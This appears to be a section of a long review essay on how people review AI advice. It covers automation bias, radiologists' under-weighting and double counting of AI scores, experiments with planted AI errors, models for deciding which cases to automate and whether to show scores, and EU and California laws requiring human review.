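The second mistake is treating the AI's score as separate evidence when it comes from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. The radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 40%. The AI, going by the same shadow, puts it at 30%. Suppose too that 35% of past patients with this pair of opinions had the condition, so the radiologist should become slightly less worried. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so on its own the AI's score looks like a warning. It multiplies the odds by

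(0.30/0.70) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 3.9.

A radiologist who counts the AI's assessment as new evidence goes from 40% to 72%. If they also give it a weight of only 0.26, they go to 49%. Either way they move in the wrong direction, because they have counted the shadow twice. In this example, underweighting the AI limits the damage from double-counting, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more without correcting the double-counting would make their estimate worse.

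The radiologists' actual answers had the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, their own probabilities rose on average after they saw it, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by how double counting would affect each one. The table uses their results, with error on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column is the product of the two before it.

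| Effect of treating the AI score as separate evidence | Share of readings | Change in error with AI | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.024 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.017 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.009 |

The contributions add up to about +0.002 because a large improvement in a quarter of the readings is roughly cancelled by small losses in the rest. A later section models double counting formally.

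Some specialists hardly respond to an AI system even when it is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. They misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases without AI and did only slightly better with it, although the AI flagged every severe case. Most of their mistakes involved a form of the disease in which the pressure difference across the valve, one of the usual measurements, looks reassuring. The AI also flagged some moderate cases, so the cardiologists had a reason not to follow it every time.

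### Accepting wrong suggestions

In other experiments, researchers plant errors in the AI's suggestions and count how many the reviewers miss. Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 online workers in the US to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each worker checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

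The workers handled about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. They caught 82% of errors like swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. All the information was on the screen, but a worker who didn't understand the rules had no reason to be suspicious.

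That may be why money didn't help. Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 for being in the most accurate tenth, and they did no better than the others. Another condition made rejecting a figure more work by requiring workers to type in the right one. These workers missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for those who only had to tick a box).

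Attitudes to AI made more difference. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey about AI at least a week before. Those with a favourable view of it missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall, as one might expect when more than half of the suggestions are wrong.

Professionals accept wrong suggestions too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. These gaps probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions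 may also have improved the radiologists' ratings.

A pathology study found a much lower figure, though it measured something different. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts did this alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), the AI was wrong and the expert, who had been correct alone, was now wrong too.

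The share of correct judgements overturned after wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the 560 estimates include some that were wrong to begin with and some where the AI was right. But some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 23% one week might estimate 27% two weeks later anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how often that happens.

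The AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong judgements. Their average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0, even though more of the switches to the AI's side of the 25% line were harmful than helpful. This can happen because a small change that crosses the line counts as a switch, just as a large one does.

In their final estimates, experts gave an average weight of 0.55 to their earlier opinion and 0.44 to the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been shown. But if two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging them is best, so a weight of 0.44 isn't by itself evidence of a mistake. Stronger evidence is that experts moved towards the AI even when its estimate was poor, though less than when it was good. With a ten-second countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The countdown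 did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by 28 points on average instead of 19.

Better AI may make people less careful. In a 2022 field experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and gave some a more accurate AI system than the rest. Compared with the other recruiters, those with the more accurate system spent less time on the résumés, followed the AI's recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments.

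Later experiments test only indirectly whether early success makes people careless. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who first saw three correct suggestions did not miss more errors afterwards than those who first saw three wrong ones. This counts against the idea, but three suggestions may be too few to create a habit, and neither group saw a system that was reliable throughout.

### When the AI gets worse and nobody says so

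Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a good system breaks down. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with AI advice. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, though the paper calls them physicians. The advice was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

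Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than if they had always followed the AI. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Afterwards, only one in eight mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, just over a third said they had noticed.

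Nobody told the participants which answers were right, so their main clue that the AI was wrong was that it disagreed with them. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate. If a physician is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI, the chance that only the AI is right is 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24, and the chance that only the physician is right is 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03. When the two disagree, the physician should therefore expect the AI to be right eight times out of nine, and defer to it.

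The same physician would expect to disagree with such a system on 2.7 sounds in ten, but the actual rate would be about 3 in ten in the first block, 4.5 in the second, 5 in the third and 7.5 in the last. The first few extra disagreements could easily be chance, but by the last block the physician would have strong evidence of a fault. Few people would notice it, because they rarely keep track of disagreements across cases while concentrating on the case in front of them, but a hospital's computer could easily count them.

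### Does it help to judge first?

A common suggestion is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This forces them to examine the case and gives them an opinion to defend. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half the participants classify each heart sound before they saw the advice, after which they could change their answer.

Judging first did not help. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, people who had judged first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. The reported spread of scores implies a 95% interval for this difference from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against. The trial therefore doesn't show that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely for people in this situation.

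Participants who judged first gave first answers that were about as accurate in the last block as at the start, and the mistakes came when they changed them. Their confidence in those first answers fell as the AI got worse, even though their accuracy did not. It seems that they took the growing disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were doing badly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation.

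Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 online participants to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They tried three ways of making people think, one of which was having them answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. Taken together, these methods led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though people liked the most effective versions least.

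A 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues suggests one reason why results differ. Radiologists who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. If judging first makes people more stubborn, it will help when the AI is poor and hurt when it is good. That can't explain the heart-sound result, though, because stubbornness would have helped in the last block. There the claim of 96% accuracy may have mattered more than the order, since people who judge first still have to decide whether to believe the AI or themselves.

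People who have already given an answer sometimes change it after seeing an AI's, for better or worse. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI system's decision and a map of the image areas behind it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same however often the AI was right, the feedback would improve overall accuracy when the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time. For students, whose accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6, the AI would have to be right more than about 42% of the time.

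Judging first also produces a record of what people think without AI, which an organisation needs to estimate how much their reviews add. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may also help people keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time.

### The same advice with a different label

It isn't yet clear whether people respond to AI in particular or to advice in general. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated the two by showing 1,339 Greek teachers the same wrong grade, 5 out of 10, and varying only whether it was attributed to a colleague or an algorithm. Each teacher saw one piece of student work. For some, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

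The error was easy to see because a list next to the work marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Teachers who saw the harsh grade from a colleague still gave grades about 1.4 points from the fair one on average, and the gap was larger when the same grade was labeled as coming from an algorithm. For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The size of the effect is less certain than the headline figure of 22% suggests. For harsh grades, the average gap was 1.39 points with the human label and 1.59 with the AI label, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. The 22% comes from a regression that estimates the difference at 0.30 points. On either estimate, the label mattered less than the grade itself, which pulled teachers well away from the fair grade under both labels.

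The teachers rated the algorithm below the human colleague on qualities such as ability and fairness, in both the harsh and the lenient version, so they didn't defer to it because they liked it. Within the harsh version, teachers who thought better of the algorithm's ability tended to leave more of the error in place. However, the researchers collected these ratings after the grading, so teachers may have adjusted their opinion of the algorithm to fit the grade they had just given.

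People's opinions of AI advice can therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will follow it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two studies in which 2,280 people read identical medical advice under different labels. They rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI was involved, even alongside a physician. Participants judged advice given to a fictional patient, whereas the teachers had to produce a grade of their own.

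### How much reviewers differ

An average can hide large differences between reviewers. In a study described in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), David Dobolyi and colleagues gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and found that ability varied widely. They also compared how people and six face-recognition systems judged the similarity of faces. The systems agreed most with the people who scored highest on the test.

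This matters for police forces and other organisations that have a person confirm a match before acting on it. A weak recogniser will often disagree with a good system and will often be wrong when they do. But the study measured agreement and did not ask anyone to review a system's proposed matches. The strongest recognisers may agree with a system because both are right, or because both make mistakes on the same pairs of faces. To find out which, an organisation would have to test its reviewers on the system's known mistakes. Dobolyi similarly argues that people's performance at the task needs measuring, just as an AI model's does.

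In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which the radiologists who judged their own accuracy most realistically benefited most. Experience did reduce reliance on the AI in the pathology study, and it reduced the harm from wrong suggestions on mammograms. But relying less on AI improves decisions only if the person can tell when the AI is wrong.

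### How people can use AI too little and too much

Professionals make both errors, so inexperience doesn't explain the conflicting results. The cardiologists and the radiologists reading chest X-rays gave AI too little weight, while the pathologists, teachers, recruiters and radiologists reading mammograms accepted its mistakes. Online participants also accepted mistakes in the studies by Beck and colleagues and by Buçinca and colleagues, but those studies are weaker evidence of how experts would behave.

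Part of the conflict arises because researchers measure under-use by how far people move towards the AI across all cases, but usually measure over-use only in cases where the AI is wrong. The same person can therefore show both. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 45% chance of a condition that is in fact absent, and treats patients above 50%. The AI gives a misleading score, one that is normally four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. Giving this score its proper weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 77%. The radiologist gives it only 0.26 of that weight, which raises the estimate to 54%, and treats the patient. Researchers studying automation bias would count this as a correct judgement overturned by AI, even though the radiologist under-used the score.

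Anyone who uses an imperfect AI system will sometimes make mistakes by following it, so evidence that people rely on it too much has to show that relying on it less would have led to better decisions overall. The heart-sound trial meets this standard in its later blocks, where people did worse than they would have done unaided. The pathology study does not meet it, because the experts' estimates improved on average.

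The response format probably matters too. The chest radiologists reported probabilities on a sliding scale, so they could move their estimates slightly towards the AI's. A radiologist who sees a suggested category for a mammogram has to accept it or choose another, which may make it easier to adopt the AI's mistake in full.

The pathologists who had been most confident working alone relied less on the AI, while those who felt most confident with its help relied on it more. In the heart-sound trial, people lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in a failing system. Reviewers are therefore more likely to ignore good advice when they are confident in themselves and more likely to accept bad advice once they have begun to doubt themselves.

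How visible an error is also makes a large difference (82% for swapped digits against 31% for misapplied rules), because people can reject only the mistakes they recognise. But visibility isn't always enough, since the teachers could have found the fair grade by counting the correct answers.

Finally, the best level of suspicion depends on how common errors are, and most of these experiments made them common. Suppose a sceptical checker catches 80% of wrong suggestions but rejects 30% of correct ones, while a trusting checker catches 60% and rejects 15%. If four suggestions in seven are wrong, as in the emissions task, the sceptic judges 76% of suggestions correctly and the trusting checker 71%. If only one in 20 is wrong, the sceptic judges 71% correctly and the trusting checker 84%. The sceptic is more accurate only when more than about 43% of suggestions are wrong. If missing an error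 is five times as bad as rejecting a correct suggestion, the sceptic is the better choice when more than about 13% are wrong.

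## Should the reviewer see the assessment, and should some cases have no reviewer?

Reviewers can go wrong in many ways when they respond to an AI score, but an organisation may not need to know why in order to decide which cases to automate and what to tell reviewers about the others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by Agarwal and colleagues, shows that, under one assumption, the organisation only has to measure how often people are right at each score.

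Suppose each case needs a yes-or-no answer, and the AI system gives a calibrated probability x that the answer is yes. V(x) is the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see x. Software that decides alone answers yes above 0.5 and no below it, so it is right with probability

max(x, 1 − x).

The organisation should automate a case if this is larger than V(x), and otherwise give it to a person. At a score of 0.9, for example, the software is right 90% of the time. If people who see that score are right only 85% of the time, because they sometimes wrongly overrule the software, the organisation should automate the case.

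A reviewer who made the best use of every score would never be less accurate than the software, since they could always copy its answer. So if reviewers' time is free, letting the software decide alone helps only because reviewers use its scores imperfectly.

This version of the rule also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The screening office could instead apply the same method to losses rather than accuracy. It would measure the average loss when clerks see a score of x, add 0.15 for their time, and compare the total with the smaller of 5x, the loss from approving on the score alone, and 1 − x, the loss from rejecting on it.

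### Exact scores or vague ones

If a person decides, the organisation still has to choose whether to show them the exact score, a vaguer label or nothing. Suppose half the cases score 0.2 and half score 0.8, and people who see these scores are right 80% of the time. Without the scores, they know only that half the answers are yes, which is the same as seeing a score of 0.5 for every case. They are then right only 65% of the time, so showing the scores is better.

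Now suppose people stop investigating when they see a confident score but still second-guess it, so they are right only 70% of the time at scores of 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.5 they investigate carefully and are right 75% of the time. Hiding the scores is now better by five percentage points.

The difference comes from the shape of V. In the first example V is convex, so a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. Merging several scores into one replaces the average of V at those scores with V at their average, which can't improve accuracy when V is convex. The best policy is then to automate the cases where the software is more accurate and show people the exact score on the rest. If V is almost a straight line over some range, merging the scores in that range barely changes accuracy.

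### When V can predict a new policy

These calculations took V(0.5) from people who saw a score of 0.5 and applied it to people who saw no score for cases that scored 0.2 or 0.8. That works only if V stays the same when the disclosure policy changes, which requires people's accuracy to depend on the probability they see, not on its wording or on the mix of cases behind it. For example, if a label of 0.7 covers a mixture of cases scoring 0.5 and 0.9, people must be as accurate on that mixture as on cases that all score 0.7.

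The assumption allows for reviewers who put in less effort when the AI is confident, and who give the score too much or too little weight. For a rational reviewer, it holds if the reviewer's information and the AI's are independent given the truth.

It can fail badly if the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues give the extreme case of a person whose information always matches the AI's. If every case scores 0.5, this person can only guess, and is right half the time. If half the cases score 0 and half score 1, the average is still 0.5, but the person already knows every answer. A radiologist and an AI system that read the same X-ray are closer to this extreme than two sources with separate evidence, so a hospital should be more cautious about relying on V.

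### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on fact-checking in two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 US adults on the research platform Prolific each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The participants could search the web, but GPT-4o had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning $20.

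This stage produced the estimate of V. The table compares it with the software's accuracy at several scores.

| AI probability that the statement is true | People who see it are right | AI alone is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% | automate |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% | person |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% | person |
| 0.65 | 67% | 65% | person |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% | automate |

People did better than the software when its score was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. V was approximately convex, so the best policy was to automate the cases where the software was confident and show people the exact score on the others.

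In September 2024, a new group of participants judged eight statements under each of five policies. The researchers had used V from the first stage to predict each policy's accuracy.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outside 0.33–0.69, people inside | exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI outside 0.40–0.67, people inside | only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
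| People, on every statement | exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People, on every statement | a score of 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81 | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, on every statement | only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points. The prediction for people who saw exact scores on every statement was the first-stage result, so its error reflects a difference between the two groups of participants. The largest error was for people who saw no score, probably because statements that are easy for the AI also tend to be easier for people, which slightly violates the assumption. When the researchers estimated V again from the second group, the same prediction was off by 2.0 points.

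Ignoring how people respond to scores would have led to much larger mistakes. Based on their accuracy without AI, we would expect people to be right about 61% of the time on statements in the lowest of the three score groups and 74% of the time on those in the highest. When they saw the scores, they were right 73% and 78% of the time.

Automating the high-confidence cases raised accuracy by 2.6 points over showing people the score on every statement, and cut the time people spent by 55%. GPT-4o alone would have been right on 73.3% of statements, so having people handle the uncertain ones added 1.6 points.

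But on those uncertain statements, showing people the AI's view added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. V is nearly straight in this range. If half the statements score 0.50 and half score 0.65, people are right about 64.5% of the time when they see the scores and about 64% when they know only the average. An organisation that pays for people's time might prefer not to show the scores, because the version without them automated slightly more statements and cut the time by 64%.

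Scores were much more useful when people had to decide every case, raising accuracy by 3.5 points over no AI assistance. Three coarse scores worked as well as exact ones. These resemble a traffic light, but participants saw numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to colours or words.

These participants learned the right answer after each statement, which few real reviewers do. The statements were also politically neutral, and nobody had a stake in the answer beyond the bonus.

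### How people misused the scores

To find out how much accuracy people lost by combining evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical classifier. It used the AI's probability and the probability that each person reported after seeing it. The classifier was right 75.3% of the time and the people were right 73.3% of the time, so with unrounded figures the share of their errors due to faulty updating was at least

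(75.32 − 73.26) / (100 − 73.26) = 7.7%.

This is a minimum because a person may know more than their reported probability shows. The classifier was only slightly more accurate than automating the confident statements and leaving the rest to people, so collecting everyone's judgement and combining it with the AI score by formula would have added little here.

People's main mistake was overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements they reported as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the tendency to give the AI too little weight would raise it by only 0.1. These estimates rely on further assumptions about how people form their opinions, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Radiologists in the earlier experiment gave their own opinion roughly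 its proper weight but gave the AI only about a quarter of its proper weight, so training that helps one group may do little for the other.

A designer might try to offset such mistakes by exaggerating the scores, for example by showing 0.95 when the AI's probability is 0.85. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may wear off as people learn that the scores aren't calibrated.

### The same people with a better AI

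V describes people, so an organisation can combine it with a new AI system's scores to estimate the best policy without running another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements and letting the model search the web. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time.

The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. But it would gain only 0.4 percentage points over full automation, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o in the same calculation. People would have to check about 35 statements for each additional correct answer, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o. At roughly 45 seconds a statement, each additional correct answer would take about 26 minutes of work. Most of the statements that still go to people have scores near the edge of the range, where people are hardly better than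 the software.

Showing people the score on every statement would now do harm. The predicted accuracy is 83.0%, or 3.4 points lower than the AI alone.

These estimates assume that V stays the same when the AI system changes, which nobody has tested with GPT-5.6 Sol. Errors in the official labels also matter more when the model makes so few mistakes. The researchers examined 20 statements where the model disagreed with the official label and found the label wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share is typical, the model's real error rate may be nearer 5% than 14%, and some of the apparent benefit of human review on the remaining statements may also come from faulty labels.

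### Withholding advice to preserve effort

In the fact-checking experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was certain than when it gave a probability of 0.5. But the information they gathered was only slightly worse on average, so hiding the AI's scores would not have been worthwhile. Reduced effort can matter much more when reviewers must work to find information.

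Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a person who decides how hard to work before knowing whether the AI will find the answer. The better the AI, the more likely it is that the person's work will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the person and the organisation want the same outcome, the person would find the right answer 80% of the time without AI, and each additional bit of effort costs more than the last. In a simple version of the model, if the AI finds the answer with probability E, the person finds it with probability 0.8 × (1 − E). The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

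E + (1 − E) × 0.8 × (1 − E).

| AI finds the answer | Person finds the answer | At least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% | 70% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 8% | 91% |

An AI system that succeeds less than 75% of the time leaves this organisation with fewer right answers than having no AI, though it makes the person's job easier. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards options that the person dislikes, which makes the person work harder to avoid them.

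A less drastic remedy than deliberately making the software worse is to withhold its advice until the person has investigated. In the earlier treatment example, an AI report on whether an illness was severe led the doctor to stop investigating, and decision quality fell from 0.364 without AI to 0.300. If the doctor instead investigates as they would without AI and only then sees the report, they still treat 44% of the mildly ill, and the report lets them treat every severe case. Decision quality then rises to about 0.41.

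This works only if the doctor doesn't expect the report. A doctor who knows it will identify every severe case has no reason to look for one, and what remains isn't worth the effort of investigating. The doctor therefore waits for the report, and decision quality is 0.300 again. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) similarly finds that a late report can still change what reviewers investigate if they know in advance which issues it will check. A hospital that always provides the advice at the end would therefore also have to hold doctors accountable for their first answers, for example by assessing those answers separately.

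### Showing evidence instead of a score

Another option is to show the reviewer the most important facts in a case without the score. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study software that processes a whole file and selects a few items for a person to read. The person can check each item and combine it with what they already know. This might reduce the double-counting that affected radiologists, because reviewers can more easily recognise evidence they have already considered than work out what a score is based on.

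The choice of which items to highlight is also informative. Suppose the screening office's software always highlights a missing payslip. A clerk who knows this and sees no mention of payslips can infer that none is missing. Guo and Spiess call such a reader sophisticated. A naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and assumes the rest is typical.

Guo and Spiess show that the best selection of items for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones and is often too hard to compute. They recommend designing for naive readers, because the best selection for them is manageable to compute as long as the number of items is limited, and a sophisticated reader never does worse with a given selection than a naive one.

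More facts aren't always better for a naive reader. An applicant's recent change of address might normally be a warning sign, but a letter from a new employer explains the move. A clerk who sees only the change of address may end up further from the truth than one who sees neither fact. In a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with a fixed list, and also did better than showing all 43 features other than the price. The readers were mathematical models, so the simulation doesn't show whether real people would benefit as much.

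### One report for two reviewers

When two people review a case, the organisation can show the assessment to only one of them. Gans considers this for journals, where an AI report on a manuscript could help referees but also give them the same blind spots. If both referees read the report, they may repeat its mistakes and check similar things, so the editor learns less from the second review.

For example, suppose a paper has a serious flaw that a referee working alone finds half the time. The AI report mentions the flaw 60% of the time. A referee who reads the report finds the flaw 90% of the time if the report mentions it, but only 20% of the time if it doesn't, because a clean report is reassuring. Overall, a referee who reads the report finds the flaw 62% of the time, so the report makes each referee more likely to find it.

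| Who gets the report | At least one finds it if the report mentions it | At least one finds it if the report doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither referee | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Both referees | 99% | 36% | 74% |
| One referee | 95% | 60% | 81% |

Giving the report to both referees is slightly worse than giving it to neither, even though each referee does better with it. Giving it to one is best, because the other still looks for flaws that aren't in the report. If the report didn't make referees complacent, so that they still found unmentioned flaws half the time, giving it to both would be best.

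Referees may already be using AI privately, and if their tools make similar errors, their reviews are already not independent. Gans argues that an official report can then help by replacing some of that private use, though giving it to only one referee may still be better than giving it to both. A journal could test this by randomly varying who receives the report and comparing how much the referees disagree. It wouldn't need to know how good the papers are, but it would have to make sure that referees follow the policy.

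### When the law requires a person

So far, the choice between a person and software has depended on the quality of decisions, but the law also limits that choice for some decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, software can decide without a reviewer, but the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

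In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So an organisation that produces scores may be subject to Article 22 even if someone else acts on them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used for hiring or deciding who is eligible for public benefits. It mainly governs how companies design these systems and does not generally require a person to review every output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two qualified people must normally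 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt some police and border uses.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, partly attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards.

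California's rule is narrower but more direct. SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027, covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

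The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision. It must describe the employee's data on request. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. The law exempts some defence and aviation work, and some employees whose union contract explicitly waives it.

### Whether a required review adds anything

One argument for requiring human review is accountability, since an employee can ask a manager to explain and defend a dismissal. Supporters also doubt that software should have the final say over people's livelihoods. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, says that automated systems can be far more efficient than people, but that relying on them for life-impacting decisions without proper oversight is potentially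 hazardous. Accountability may be worth having even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate, so the fact-checking results aren't enough to decide whether to require human review.

The right to contest a decision can also improve accuracy, because people know things about their own cases. In the screening office, reviewing every refusal at a score of 0.70 was worth nothing. Of 100 such applicants, 30 are eligible. Suppose 20 of them appeal, along with 7 of the 70 who are ineligible. Only about 26% of those who appeal are then ineligible, so reviewing an appeal is worth about 0.54, more than three times its cost. Reviewing only appeals misses the 10 eligible applicants who don't appeal, perhaps because they don't know they can.

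The main objection is that a required check may be a formality. SB 947 allows the reviewer to corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a worker for low output, but the worker's scanner was broken for a week. A manager who compares the software's figures with the scanner's log will find that they match. The manager would discover the fault by talking to the worker or a colleague, but the law lists witness interviews only as an optional source.

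Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not be enough either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause people to rely too much on those systems. A caseworker with two minutes per file may know about automation bias and still have no time to look for mistakes.

Requiring a person to make every decision can also lower accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 2.6 points lower than when the confident cases were automated, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the predicted drop is nearly 4 points. Where the law requires a person to decide, those results support showing people the AI score, at least if they can't easily find the answer themselves.

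An organisation can't tell whether its reviews are a formality just from how often reviewers overturn the software, because good software rarely needs overturning. It could instead add a few invented cases in which the software's recommendation is clearly wrong, and count how many of those recommendations its reviewers approve.

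## When do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

In the fact-checking experiment, dividing the statements between GPT-4o and people gave slightly better results than either achieved alone. In most experiments, a person sees an AI suggestion but makes every decision. On average, people in these experiments do better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

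*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. The paper expresses all 370 resulting comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation of the results. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

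| People with AI, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when the task was to decide | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when the task was to create something | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, when people were stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when AI was stronger | −0.54 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could easily be zero, though it is significantly higher than the figure for decisions.

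Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the last two rows. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%. We would expect the hotel result if people move only part of the way towards a better adviser. That can't explain the bird result, because 90% is higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

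Comparing with the better of the two is a demanding standard. The better one is whichever scored higher in the experiment, so luck slightly inflates its score, and an organisation may not know in advance which it will be. Results also vary a lot around the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

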